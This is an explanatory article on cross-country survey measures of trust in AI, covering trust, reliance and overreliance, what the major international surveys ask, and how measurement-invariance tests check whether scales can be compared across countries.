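# Cross-country measures of trust in AI: whether they can be compared and whether they predict overreliance

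## Trust, reliance and overreliance

Cross-country measures of trust in AI are survey scores for how willing people in different countries are to depend on artificial intelligence. Researchers ask a sample of people in each country the same questions, translated where needed, then average the answers and rank the countries. Gillespie and colleagues did this in 47 countries for the Melbourne/KPMG survey, published in 2025. Companies and governments use the rankings to judge where people rely too much on AI and to guess what AI policy the public will accept.

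*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which average trust in AI systems ranged from 47.39 in Spain to 79.80 in Malaysia on a scale from 0 to 100. A company releasing a medical chatbot in both countries might see these scores and give Malaysian users extra warnings, assuming that people who trust AI more will accept more of its mistakes.

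That may be right, but the two scores don't establish it. The proposal needs three things to be true:

1. The scores mean the same in both countries, so that a Malaysian and a Spaniard who trust AI equally would get equal scores.
2. Within a country, people who report more trust accept more wrong answers.
3. Between countries, higher average trust also goes with more acceptance of wrong answers.

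A relation within countries doesn't guarantee the same relation between them. Here is a made-up case, with each country split into a less trusting and a more trusting half:

| Group | Trust score | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country A, less trusting half | 40 | 30% |
| Country A, more trusting half | 60 | 40% |
| Country B, less trusting half | 60 | 20% |
| Country B, more trusting half | 80 | 30% |

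In both countries, the more trusting half accepts more wrong answers. But country B has higher average trust than country A (70 against 50), and people there accept fewer wrong answers on average (25% against 35%), perhaps because its schools teach people to check what they read. A company that used trust scores to decide where to add extra warnings would choose country B, although people in country A accept more wrong answers.

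Trust plays different roles in different societies. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how trust affects people's use of machines, describes a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans. The Americans generally trusted other people more, while the Japanese put more value on dealings based on personal relationships. One explanation is that stable, mutually committed relationships reduce uncertainty, so people have less need for trust. If so, the lower Japanese score does not mean that people in Japan depended on each other less. Lee and See concluded that researchers may need to verify findings about trust in automation again in each new culture.

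### Belief, attitude and behaviour

In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean a belief, an attitude or an act. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) separates some of these meanings with the example of a car's navigation system, which can be extended to cover the rest. Suppose a driver, Marta, has a flight to catch, and her navigation app tells her to leave the motorway at the next exit.

Perceived trustworthiness is Marta's belief that the app is accurate, safe and fair. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) divides the corresponding belief about a colleague into ability, benevolence and integrity. For an app, these might be whether it finds good routes, whether it serves Marta or someone who pays to have traffic sent past them, and whether it follows acceptable rules about her location data. Marta can be wrong about each of these, so the app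 may be better or worse than she believes.

Trust is harder to define. Mayer and colleagues defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters. Lee and See defined it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Wisniewski and colleagues argue that these differ because Mayer's willingness is an intention, while Lee and See's attitude is closer to perceived trustworthiness. The distinction is reasonable, but most questionnaires are too coarse to measure it. Survey researchers can keep what they need from both definitions by treating trust in AI as an attitude, the willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well. Marta trusts the app if she is willing to let catching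 her flight depend on its route. She may believe that the app is usually accurate and still be unwilling to do that today.

Reliance is behaviour. Marta relies on the app if she takes the exit it suggests, whether or not the exit is a good idea. Mayer and colleagues proposed that people act when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive, so with the same level of trust, Marta might follow the app on a free afternoon but not on the way to the airport. Lee and See proposed a longer sequence, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. Marta may trust the app and intend to follow it, but miss the exit because she is in the wrong lane.

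People can also rely on a system they distrust. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (Eckhardt, Kühl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a judge who uses COMPAS, a system that classifies how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The judge distrusts it after a bad experience but still bases the sentence on it, for lack of an alternative or to hand off responsibility. In a survey, this judge would report low trust. For such reasons, Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, warns against using either trust or behaviour as a proxy for the other.

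Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, as when the app sends Marta to an exit that leads to a closed road and she takes it. Underreliance means rejecting a correct output, as when the motorway is blocked ahead and the app suggests a way round, but she stays where she is. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

Suppose the app advises Marta on 20 trips, well on 15 of them and badly on 5, and she follows 12 of the good suggestions and 3 of the bad. She has relied on it in 15 trips out of 20, or 75%. Her overreliance, as a share of the wrong outputs, is 3 out of 5, or 60%. Her underreliance is 3 out of 15, or 20%. Now suppose that her brother also follows the app 15 times out of 20, but picks exactly the 15 good suggestions. His reliance is the same as hers and his overreliance is zero. So even a trust score that predicted reliance perfectly would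 fail to tell these two apart, and the company with the chatbot wants to know which kind of user it has. (There is a further wrinkle. If Marta was going to take that exit anyway, her taking it is no evidence that the app influenced her, and Eckhardt and colleagues note that some researchers therefore count only the cases where people change their minds.)

Some old evidence suggests that people who tend to trust automation notice more of its failures than people who don't. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to sort people by their general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%. This is a single result, and Lee and See call it unexpected, but it is a reason to test the claim that trusting people accept more errors instead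 of assuming it.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Marta's trust in her app has several sources, and a survey can't measure all of them. The usual way to sort them comes from a review by Hoff and Bashir (2015), also called *Trust in automation*. They examined 101 papers, containing 127 studies in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, and found three layers of variation in trust.

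Dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust automation, whatever the system or context. It differs with culture, age, gender and personality, and Marta has it before she installs anything. Situational trust depends on the circumstances. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists self-confidence, weather, light and road conditions among the influences on drivers. Marta might follow the app without question in a strange city at night but ignore it near home. Learned trust comes from what she knows about the system. It forms partly before use, from reviews or a friend's recommendation, and partly during use, as when the app sends her down a flooded street and she adjusts her trust in it.

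A general population survey mostly measures dispositional trust, because respondents answer at home, outside any situation where they have to rely on a system, and the question is often about "AI systems" in general. But this disposition may itself depend on experience. *More Than a Feeling* (Miller, Kraus and colleagues, 2021), a study of people's first encounters with a household robot, uses a model in which the general propensity to trust automation develops from a person's history with technology. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will probably have that chatbot in mind when answering about "AI". If so, a national average partly reflects which systems people in the country have used and how well those systems work in their language.

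Survey researchers can get closer to measuring learned trust by naming an application, and doing so changes the answers. In a global survey of 48,340 people that Everett and colleagues cite, respondents were more willing to trust AI in healthcare than generative AI or AI for managing staff. But these surveys cannot measure either situational trust or the trust that changes while a person works with a system. Overreliance happens during that work, for example when a particular person on a deadline gets a particular wrong answer.

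According to research that Lee and See summarise, a general predisposition to trust matters most while a situation is ambiguous, and less as a relationship develops. If this also holds for AI, survey scores should be most informative about a country's first weeks with the medical chatbot and rather uninformative about people who have used it for a year. That is a guess, and *Trust in AI Revisited* (2026) describes the frameworks that researchers have carried over from automation to AI as largely theoretical and insufficiently validated.

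### Constructs, items and scales

Nobody can observe Marta's trust. A researcher sees only which boxes she ticks and infers the trust from them. Psychologists call the unobserved quantity a construct. An item is one question or statement, such as "The system is reliable", which she might answer on seven points from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A scale is a set of items that researchers combine into one score, often by averaging. (Confusingly, people also call the seven points a scale.)

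Mayer and colleagues thought trust was the most problematic part of their model to measure. They saw no way to measure it except with a survey or something similar, because a willingness to take risks, unlike risk-taking itself, doesn't show in what people do.

Researchers use several items because any single item picks up other things besides trust. Marta may mark "The system is reliable" low because the app crashed this morning. Averaging several items tends to cancel out such accidents, but not distortions that push every item in the same direction. If people in one country tend to agree with whatever statement they read, or if the translator had to render "trust" with a word closer to "faith", the average of ten items can be as distorted as a single item. Everett and colleagues warn that the cross-cultural differences they review may reflect who took part, how people habitually answer,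 or a lack of measurement invariance. Measurement invariance means that people with the same level of the construct give the same expected answers in every group.

The content of the items also matters. One widely used scale of trust in automation includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". Both items are about perceived trustworthiness, the first in performance and the second in morals, rather than willingness to depend on the system. Everett and colleagues largely accept this mixture because they think it is difficult, and perhaps not even desirable, to separate what people expect of a system from their trust in it. Wisniewski and colleagues are stricter, and hold that even a direct question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures perceived trustworthiness, and that what people do with the system depends on how they weigh this against the risk.

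The stricter view seems safer for comparing countries, because two countries could have the same average score for different reasons. People in one might think highly of AI but be unwilling to risk much on it, while people in the other might have doubts but be ready to depend on it anyway. The company with the chatbot would want to treat those two countries differently.

### Whether trust in AI is trust at all

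Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word to use about AI. Everett and colleagues quote one who calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense" and another who writes that "people trust people, not technology". On this view, trusting someone involves more than expecting a result. If a friend promises to drive Marta to the airport and doesn't turn up, she will feel let down because she had counted on the friend's good will or sense of obligation. A navigation app has neither, so she can rely on it, as she relies on a chair to hold her, but she can't trust it.

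Mayer and colleagues' definition partly supports the philosophers' view, because it applies only to another party whom the truster perceives to act with volition. They wrote that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather.

The reply depends on the word "perceives". Psychologists can study whether people treat an AI system as if it could take part in a relationship of trust, whether or not it actually can. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint whose participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, but not of trusting the moon or the number five. Lee and See had made a related point about older machines. Automation has no intentions of its own, but it embodies those of its designers, and people tend to attribute motives to it as it takes on human features such as speech.

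This reply seems sufficient for surveys, since pollsters can count the people who believe in ghosts without settling whether ghosts exist. A philosopher who is still unpersuaded can rename the construct "willingness to depend on AI" without changing the content of the three claims about Spain and Malaysia. "Reliance" would be a worse name, because experimenters need that word for what Marta does at the exit.

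The objection that a machine is an odd thing to trust still has some force, because a person who reports trusting AI may be thinking of the people behind it, such as the developer, the hospital or the regulator. Everett and colleagues suggest that the high scores in several countries, including Malaysia, might reflect people's trust in their governments to regulate AI well. Part of the gap between 79.80 and 47.39 would then reflect different levels of confidence in governments, which would help the company very little in predicting who will notice when the chatbot gets a dose wrong.

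## What the international surveys ask

The company with the medical chatbot won't find a score for Malaysia in the Melbourne/KPMG survey, which doesn't cover that country. Spain ranks 13th of the 47 countries surveyed, with more than half of Spaniards willing to trust AI. That is odd, since Spain had the lowest average in the review that Everett and colleagues cite.

A country's place in a ranking depends on which other countries are in it, who answered, what the researchers asked and which answers they counted as trust, so Spain's place can change even if Spaniards' opinions have not. Most of this information is in a survey's documentation, often in an appendix or in small print under a chart, and the ranking is hard to interpret without it.

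### The Melbourne/KPMG questions

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports on an online survey of 48,340 people, conducted between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with 1,001 to 1,098 respondents in each country. They came from research panels, pools of people who have agreed to take surveys. A university team ran the survey, and KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, helped pay for it.

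The team defines trust much as Mayer and colleagues do. It measures trust with seven items that begin "How willing are you to…", which people answer on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". One item ends with "Rely on information or content provided by an AI system", another is about sharing information about yourself so that the system can do something for you, and a third ends with "Trust AI systems".

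For the chatbot company, people's willingness to rely on AI output matters much more than their willingness to share data. With healthcare AI, 57% of people were willing to share information, but only 48% were willing to rely on the output. So a country could get a high trust score partly because its people are willing to share their medical records, which has little to do with whether they would notice a wrong dose.

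A separate nine-item scale measures perceived trustworthiness. People say how far they agree that most AI applications "Produce output that is accurate", for example, or "Are safe and secure to use". Overall, 58% saw AI systems as trustworthy. They thought better of the systems' ability (65%) than of their safety and ethics (52%). Gillespie and colleagues note that perceived trustworthiness is usually higher than trust, since only trust involves a risk. People who score high on one scale mostly score high on the other (the correlation is 0.79, where 1 would be perfect), but a country's averages on the two scales can still differ.

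Before answering either set of questions, each respondent read a description of one of four uses of AI, which the researchers assigned at random. The answers varied with the use:

| Use of AI | Willing to trust it | Had experience with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 52% | 18% |
| AI in general | 45% | 59% |
| Generative AI | 44% | 50% |
| Human resources | 42% | 21% |

Healthcare AI is the most trusted use, and the one that the fewest people knew they had encountered. Most people who said they would trust it were therefore responding to a description of a system that doctors use to inform their decisions. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trust in the medical profession explains part of the high score. Trusting such a system is rather different from trusting a chatbot that patients consult alone.

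Random assignment makes comparisons between countries fairer, because every country's score combines the same four uses in the same proportions. But it leaves only about 250 people per use in each country. The margin of error for a percentage is about 3 points with a random sample of 1,000 and about 6 points with 250. The company could look up how much Spaniards trust healthcare AI, but a five-point difference from Italy could be due to chance.

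### Where the researchers draw the line

Across all 47 countries, 46% of people were willing to trust AI. The figure was 57% in emerging economies and 39% in advanced ones, as the International Monetary Fund classifies them. Nigeria came first with 79%, and Japan and Finland came last with 25 to 28%. (The 46% is not a world average. Each country contributed about 1,000 people, so Estonia counts for about as much as India.)

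"Willing" covers the three answers above the midpoint, including "somewhat willing". Another 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. The report's summary combines these two groups when it describes 54% of people as wary about trusting AI. Acceptance of AI is measured on a five-point scale, and the report's figure of 72% includes people who chose the middle answer, "moderately". Only 33% accept AI highly or completely. Part of the gap between the 46% who trust AI and the 72% who accept it exists because the middle answer is counted as acceptance but not as trust, though some people surely do accept AI without trusting it.

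Averages avoid this problem, and the report includes them in an appendix. On the trust scale from 1 to 7, Nigeria averages 5.3, India 5.2, Spain 4.3 and Finland 3.2. Japan averages 3.5, the same as France and Germany, although a smaller share of Japanese are willing to trust AI. This can happen if more Japanese choose the midpoint, since a person who moves from 5 to 4 drops out of the "willing" group but hardly changes the average. We can't tell from the percentages whether choosing the midpoint reflects an opinion about AI or a habit of avoiding strong answers.

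The averages in the lower half of the ranking are also close together. The 21 countries from 26th place (the United Kingdom) to 46th (Japan) all average between 3.5 and 3.9, and within that range a drop of 0.2 points moves a country down about ten places. The gap between Nigeria and Finland is large, but Sweden ranks above Canada by only 0.1 points.

### Who answered, and what the team checked

Gillespie and colleagues had professional translators translate the survey into each country's main language or languages, and had other translators translate it back into English to catch changes in meaning. They removed people who answered implausibly fast or failed attention checks. They reported only differences that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter. This was sensible, because in a sample of 48,340 almost any difference can be statistically significant. They ran two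 large pilot tests, in which people judged whether new questions covered what they were supposed to measure. But all the pilot respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, so the pilots couldn't detect questions that make sense in English but not in, say, Japanese.

The samples match official statistics on age, gender and region, with some exceptions. In eight countries the panels had trouble reaching people over 65. In Slovenia, for example, people over 65 make up 27% of the target population but 11% of the sample. Respondents in China, Egypt and Nigeria were more urban than the population.

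Education is a bigger problem. In the Indian sample, 87% of people had a university degree, as did 82% in Egypt and 78% in Nigeria, compared with 31% in Germany. According to the report, its samples in emerging economies tend to overrepresent university-educated people, who also report more trust in AI. So the trust averages for India, Egypt and Nigeria are probably too high.

To check whether this explains the results, the team compared countries again while controlling for age and education, and the pattern of differences stayed the same. This is good evidence that emerging economies don't look more trusting only because their samples contain more graduates. But statistical controls can only adjust for differences among the people who answered. Of roughly 1,000 Indians in the sample, about 130 had no degree, and all of those had joined an online panel, so they may not represent farmers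 who have never filled in a survey on a phone. If the company's chatbot will reach such farmers through a village clinic, the Indian score doesn't measure their trust in AI.

The appendix also reports how consistently people answered the items within each scale. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when people who give a high answer to one item also give high answers to the others. Alpha ranges from 0.81 to 0.96 across the survey's scales, which is good, but a high alpha doesn't show that scores can be compared between countries. If every Nigerian marked every item one point higher than a Finn with the same trust would, alpha would not change, but the comparison between the two countries would be wrong by a full point.

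Finding out whether people with equal trust give equal answers requires a test of measurement invariance. The methods appendix reports reliability and dimensionality (whether a set of items measures one thing or several) but no invariance test across countries. The report does fit a large statistical model of what drives trust to 46,524 respondents. The model fits well, but this doesn't establish invariance, because a model can fit the pooled answers of many countries even when some items work differently in a few of them. Gillespie and colleagues deposited the report with the University of Melbourne without a technical supplement. Anyone planning to base a decision on the ranking should look for a later paper that includes the test, or ask the team for the item-level answers.

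### The other surveys

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks mainly about feelings. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), it asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports medians across those countries of 34% more concerned, 16% more excited and 42% equally both. In the United States, concern has since become the majority view. When Pew surveyed 3,488 Americans in June 2026, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited.

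This question makes people weigh one feeling against the other, so someone who is both very excited and very worried gives the same answer as someone who feels little of either. Ipsos has tracked 32 countries for five years, and its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) treats excitement and nervousness as separate. It finds them nearly equal worldwide and often present in the same people. The Melbourne/KPMG answers show the same overlap. In emerging economies, 74% of people felt at least moderately excited about AI and 56% at least moderately worried, so at least 30% must have felt both.

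Trust in companies is a separate subject. Edelman, a public relations firm, has surveyed trust in institutions for 26 years. Its *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026) surveyed 33,938 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2025. In Edelman's standard question, people rate how much they trust an institution "to do what is right" on a nine-point scale, and the top four points count as trust. The answers depend a lot on which country's companies people have in mind. Edelman (2026) found that 58% of Japanese respondents trusted global companies headquartered in Japan, but on average only 29% trusted those from foreign countries. A Japanese respondent who thinks of American chatbots when asked about "AI companies" may therefore report much less trust than one who thinks of Japanese electronics firms. Edelman's poll specifically about AI, *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads*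 (2025), covered only five countries, too few for a ranking.

Gillespie and colleagues asked how much confidence people have in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. They used a more generous cut-off, counting "moderate confidence", the middle answer, as confidence. By this measure, 64% of people in advanced economies and 84% in emerging ones were confident. If only high confidence counts, the figures fall to 30% and 55%.

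*Who lets AI take over* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to asking about use. It analysed the answers of 30,994 people in 35 countries who took an online survey in summer 2023. Respondents answered four statements about handing a role to AI, each with four possible answers and no neutral option. On average across countries, 76% agreed that they would use an AI companion, 61% that they would talk through a minor mental health problem with a chatbot, 50% that they would let an AI teach their child, and 45% that they would let an AI doctor diagnose them.

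The statement about a companion describes something "to support me in day-to-day tasks", which sounds more like an assistant than a friend, and Yankouskaya and colleagues accept that people probably read it in different ways. Their measure of trust in online information, which predicted willingness best, has a puzzling description. Its top answer is "completely trust", yet higher scores supposedly mean less trust.

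Medicine is the most trusted use of AI in the Melbourne/KPMG survey, but it is the role that people are least willing to hand over to AI in the 35-country study. The years and samples differ, but the wording may be enough to explain the gap, since the first survey is about doctors using AI and the second is about AI acting as the doctor. The company's chatbot is closer to the second case, so the 35-country result is probably the better guide to how patients will see it.

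Here are the questions side by side:

| Subject | Source | What people answered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in AI | Gillespie and colleagues | How willing they are to rely on AI, share information with it and trust it (7 points) | 46% willing |
| Trust in companies | Gillespie and colleagues | Confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest (5 points) | At least moderate for 64% in advanced and 84% in emerging economies |
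| Trust in companies | Edelman | Trust in global companies from a given country "to do what is right" (9 points) | 60% of Americans trust American companies, 44% foreign ones |
| Trust in regulators | Pew Research Center | Trust in their own country, the EU, the US and China to regulate AI | Medians for China: 27% trust it, 60% don't |
| Excitement | Poushter and colleagues | More concerned, more excited, or equally both | Medians of 34%, 16% and 42% |
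| Excitement | Ipsos | Excitement and nervousness, separately | Nearly equal worldwide |
| Willingness to use | Yankouskaya and colleagues | "I would let myself be diagnosed by an AI generated doctor" (4 points) | 45% agree |

None of these questions is about accepting wrong answers. The closest are the Melbourne/KPMG survey's workplace questions about using AI output without checking it.

### How a country's rank changes with the question

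Brazil ranks ninth of 47 countries for trust in AI in the Melbourne/KPMG survey. In Pew's survey it is among the five most worried countries, with about half of Brazilians more concerned than excited. These results don't conflict, since 75% of the Brazilian respondents in the Melbourne/KPMG survey were also worried about AI. A student in São Paulo might happily let a chatbot explain her chemistry homework and still fear what AI will do to elections. But an analyst who saw only Pew's ranking might assume Brazilians are sceptics who will check everything a chatbot tells them, and one who saw only the trust ranking might assume the opposite.

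Within a single survey, Israel ranks above Lithuania on trust, meaning willingness to depend on AI, but below it on perceived trustworthiness, meaning whether people think AI is accurate and safe. Israel is 15th for trust and 31st for perceived trustworthiness, while Lithuania is 40th and 19th. The differences in average scores are modest, with Israel at 4.1 and Lithuania at 3.7 for trust, and 4.4 and 4.6 for perceived trustworthiness. The ranks exaggerate these differences because many countries in the middle have similar scores.

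Countries rank differently again on trust in regulators. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average is 54%, and Singapore's share is 81%. On trust in AI itself, the Melbourne/KPMG survey ranks the United States 27th of 47 countries and Singapore 16th. Americans' low trust in their government as a regulator is useful for predicting how they will react to a new AI law, but it is weak evidence that they distrust chatbots more than Finns do.

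A country can rank first on one question and last on another that sounds nearly the same. According to IT-Online, Pew found that 53% of Japanese had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share among its 25 countries. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, Japan has the lowest self-reported knowledge of AI of all 47 countries, at 2.0 out of 5. People can hear a lot about AI without feeling that they understand it, and people in Japan may also be more modest about what they know.

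This makes it risky to combine the surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on Ipsos, Pew, the Melbourne/KPMG survey and others to describe public opinion in more than 30 countries, and finds that Southeast Asians are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. When the answers to several questions agree, the general pattern deserves more confidence than any one of them. But a reader can't fill a gap in one ranking with a number from another, for example by estimating Malaysia's missing trust score from how much people in neighbouring countries trust their regulators.

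### Why a single question can't be tested

Most of the results from Pew, Ipsos and Edelman rest on one question per subject. A single question is cheap to ask and easy to explain, but however many people answer it, their answers alone can't show whether people in different countries understood it the same way.

Suppose that people in two countries answer one question about trust in AI, and the averages are 4 in country A and 5 in country B. Perhaps people in B trust AI more. Or perhaps they trust it exactly as much, but the translator chose a milder word for "trust", so that everyone in B gives an answer one point higher than they otherwise would. In simplified form, with trust measured in the same points as the answers,

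average answer = average trust + shift from the question,

where the shift is whatever moves the answers in that country apart from trust. The survey supplies the left-hand side. There are two unknowns on the right and nothing to separate them. Asking 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would make the 4 and the 5 more precise, and the two explanations would fit just as well as before.

Several questions give the researcher something to compare. Say that the averages on three questions are 4, 4 and 4 in country A, and 5, 4 and 4 in country B. If the three questions measure the same trust, more trust in B should have raised all three answers, so the first question looks suspicious. This is the idea behind invariance tests, and it is why the seven-item Melbourne/KPMG scale could go through one. A bad translation of "trust", for instance, could show up as a mismatch between "Trust AI systems" and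 the item about relying on AI output. (A habit of answering that raises all seven items equally would still go unnoticed.)

The four statements in the 35-country study could go through such a test too. Yankouskaya and colleagues found that a single general willingness to hand roles to AI accounts well for the answers to all four, but they analysed all the countries together, so this doesn't show whether the statements work the same way in Egypt and France. They warn that neither the survey's design nor its weighting suits inferences across countries, and propose that future surveys give people everywhere the same short scenarios to reduce differences in how they interpret the questions.

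## How to test whether a scale measures the same thing in each country

If a scale asks several questions about trust, a researcher can model how each answer depends on trust and check whether the same model fits every country.

### The measurement model

The usual formula comes from factor analysis, which treats trust as an unobserved cause of the answers:

answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

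In symbols, for one person answering one item, y = ν + λη + ε.

- y is the answer, such as 5 on a seven-point scale.
- η (eta) is the person's trust. It has no natural zero, so the analyst chooses a reference value, often the average in one of the countries, and counts up or down from there.
- ν (nu) is the intercept, the answer we expect from someone whose trust is at the reference value.
- λ (lambda) is the loading, the number of points by which the expected answer rises when trust rises by one unit.
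- ε (epsilon) is the error, which covers everything else that affected this answer, such as a misread word. Errors average out to zero within a country.

Suppose Marta's trust is 1.5 units above the reference value, and she answers an item with an intercept of 4.0 and a loading of 1.0. The model predicts an answer of 5.5. If she ticks 5, the error is −0.5.

Each item has an intercept and a loading, which may differ between countries. Seven items in 47 countries could have 329 different intercepts and 329 loadings. If people with equal trust have the same expected answers in every country, each item needs only one intercept and one loading across all countries, which makes seven of each.

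The errors cancel out in a country's average. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) gives what remains as μ = ν + λα, where μ is the average answer to an item, ν is the item's intercept, λ is its loading and α is the country's average trust. So two countries' average answers can differ because of intercepts, loadings or trust, but people read a ranking as if only trust mattered.

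### How one shifted intercept creates a gap

In this invented example, people in countries A and B have the same average trust, which we take as the reference value. The survey has three items, about relying on AI output, sharing data with AI and trusting AI systems. All the loadings are 1.0, and all the intercepts are 4.0 except one. In country B, the translator rendered "rely on" with a phrase closer to "make use of", which people find easier to agree to, so that item's intercept is 5.2.

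| Item | Average answer in A | Average answer in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rely on AI output | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Share data with AI | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Trust AI systems | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Scale average | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Country B ranks above country A by 0.4 points, with no difference in trust behind it. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, 0.4 points is the whole distance between 26th and 46th place. (That survey has seven items, so one item that shifted by 1.2 would move the average by only 0.17, but that could still be worth several places.)

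To detect the problem, a researcher fits a model in which the intercepts are the same in both countries. In this model, only higher trust can explain higher answers in B, and higher trust would raise all three answers equally. The best-fitting estimate is that trust is 0.4 higher in B, which predicts a gap of 0.4 on every item. The real gaps are 1.2, 0 and 0, so the model is wrong by 0.8 on one item and by 0.4 on each of the others, which is evidence that the intercepts differ.

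If the translator had instead shifted all three items by 1.2, a model in which trust is 1.2 higher in B would fit perfectly, and the test would not detect the problem.

### How unequal loadings distort a correlation

Loadings matter most when a researcher compares relationships, for example how closely trust goes with accepting wrong answers.

Suppose that in both countries, trust has a correlation of 0.5 with the share of wrong answers that people accept, and trust and each item's error have a variance of 1. In country A, all three items have a loading of 1.0. In country B, the item about relying on AI output also has a loading of 1.0, but the other two have loadings of only 0.25, perhaps because people there decide whether to share data mainly by what they think of the data protection authority, and use the local word for "trust" mostly about relatives.

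The researcher can't observe trust, so she averages the three answers and correlates this score with the wrong answers accepted. She will find a correlation of

0.5 × m / √(m² + 1/3),

where m is the average loading and 1/3 is the error variance that remains after averaging three items. In country A, m is 1.0 and the correlation is 0.43. In country B, m is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.33. Both are below 0.5, because random error always weakens a correlation, but the weak items make it worse in B. She might tell the company with the medical chatbot that trust predicts overreliance better in A, when it predicts it equally well in both.

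Unequal loadings distort averages too. If everyone's trust rose by one unit, the score would rise by 1.0 in country A and by 0.5 in country B. Comparing averages therefore requires equal loadings as well as equal intercepts.

### The steps of the test

The standard procedure is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. It is "confirmatory" because the researcher specifies beforehand which items measure which construct, and "multi-group" because she fits the model to all the countries together. The order of the steps, as van de Vijver, Avvisati and colleagues (2019), in *Invariance analyses in large-scale studies*, describe it, is as follows:

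1. Fit the model in each country separately, to see whether it works there at all.
2. Fit it to all the countries together, with the same structure but different loadings and intercepts.
3. Make the loadings equal across countries, and check whether the fit gets much worse.
4. Make the intercepts equal as well, and check again.

If the fit gets much worse at some step, the data don't support that level of invariance. A few researchers go on to make the error variances equal too. The levels have these names:

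| Level | Held equal across countries | What it lets a researcher compare | What failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Which items measure which construct | Structure only | In one country, willingness to share data is a separate matter from trust |
| Metric | Loadings as well | How trust relates to other things | An item follows trust closely in one country and barely at all in another |
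| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average trust | People with equal trust give different answers to an item |
| Strict | Error variances as well | Correlations that use plain averages of the items | Answers to an item are noisier in one country |

Research on trust in political institutions provides an example of configural failure. *Testing the Measurement Invariance of Political Trust across the Globe* (Breustedt, 2018) analyses answers from people in 32 democracies to six questions about their confidence in parliament, parties, the government, the civil service, the courts and the police. By two of the three fit measures used, a model with one general form of political trust fitted well in only eight countries, while a model that separated trust in institutions that represent people from trust in those that carry out the law fitted well in 28.

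The civil service item caused trouble because some people may see the civil service as applying the law, like the police, and others as an arm of the government. After dropping that item and revising the model, Breustedt established configural invariance in 19 countries, but equal loadings and thresholds (which replace intercepts when researchers treat answers as ordered categories) in only three. Ranking the 32 countries by the average of all six answers would have mixed two attitudes.

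A scale with three items can't fail the configural test. The model has to reproduce six numbers calculated from the answers, three variances and three covariances (which measure how much pairs of answers move together). It also has six quantities to adjust, three loadings and three error variances, so it fits however people understood the questions. With seven items there are 28 numbers and only 14 adjustable quantities, so the model can fit badly if its structure is wrong.

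Metric invariance permits comparisons of covariances and regression slopes. Correlations need a bit more care because they also depend on how widely trust varies within each country. But metric invariance doesn't permit comparisons of averages. The invented survey with the "make use of" item would pass the metric test perfectly because all its loadings are equal. So if a report claims "measurement invariance" without naming the level, its evidence may not support its ranking.

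Most researchers skip strict invariance because, as Leitgöb and colleagues explain, it doesn't directly affect the relationships and averages that the factor model estimates. This is reasonable for people who use those estimates, but many analysts just average the items, and then unequal error affects correlations. If all the loadings in country B were 1.0 but the error variances were 4 instead of 1, the correlation there would again be 0.33 instead of 0.43.

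### How much misfit is too much

Loadings and intercepts are never exactly equal across countries in real data, so the analyst has to decide how much difference to tolerate. The traditional measure of misfit, the chi-square statistic, grows with the gap between the data and the model's predictions, and also with the number of respondents. If it rises significantly when the analyst constrains the loadings to be equal across countries, the loadings differ by more than chance would explain.

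In a large survey, the chi-square test nearly always rejects equal loadings. Van de Vijver and colleagues illustrate this with three questions about admitting immigrants, which 12,981 people in France answered over seven rounds of a survey. They compared years instead of countries, but the method is the same. Requiring the loadings to be equal produced a chi-square of 79.46 with 12 degrees of freedom (the number of equalities tested). The test rejects equality above about 21. With a tenth as many respondents and the same differences between rounds, we would expect a chi-square of about 19, which would pass. The differences were real but tiny, and they were significant only because the sample was so large.

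For this reason most analysts look at two other measures. The comparative fit index, or CFI, shows how much better the model does than a baseline model in which the items have nothing to do with one another:

CFI = 1 − (chi-square − df) / (baseline chi-square − baseline df)

Here df stands for degrees of freedom. A CFI of 1 is perfect, and analysts usually want at least 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA, expresses misfit per degree of freedom and per person:

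RMSEA = √[(chi-square − df) / (df × number of people)]

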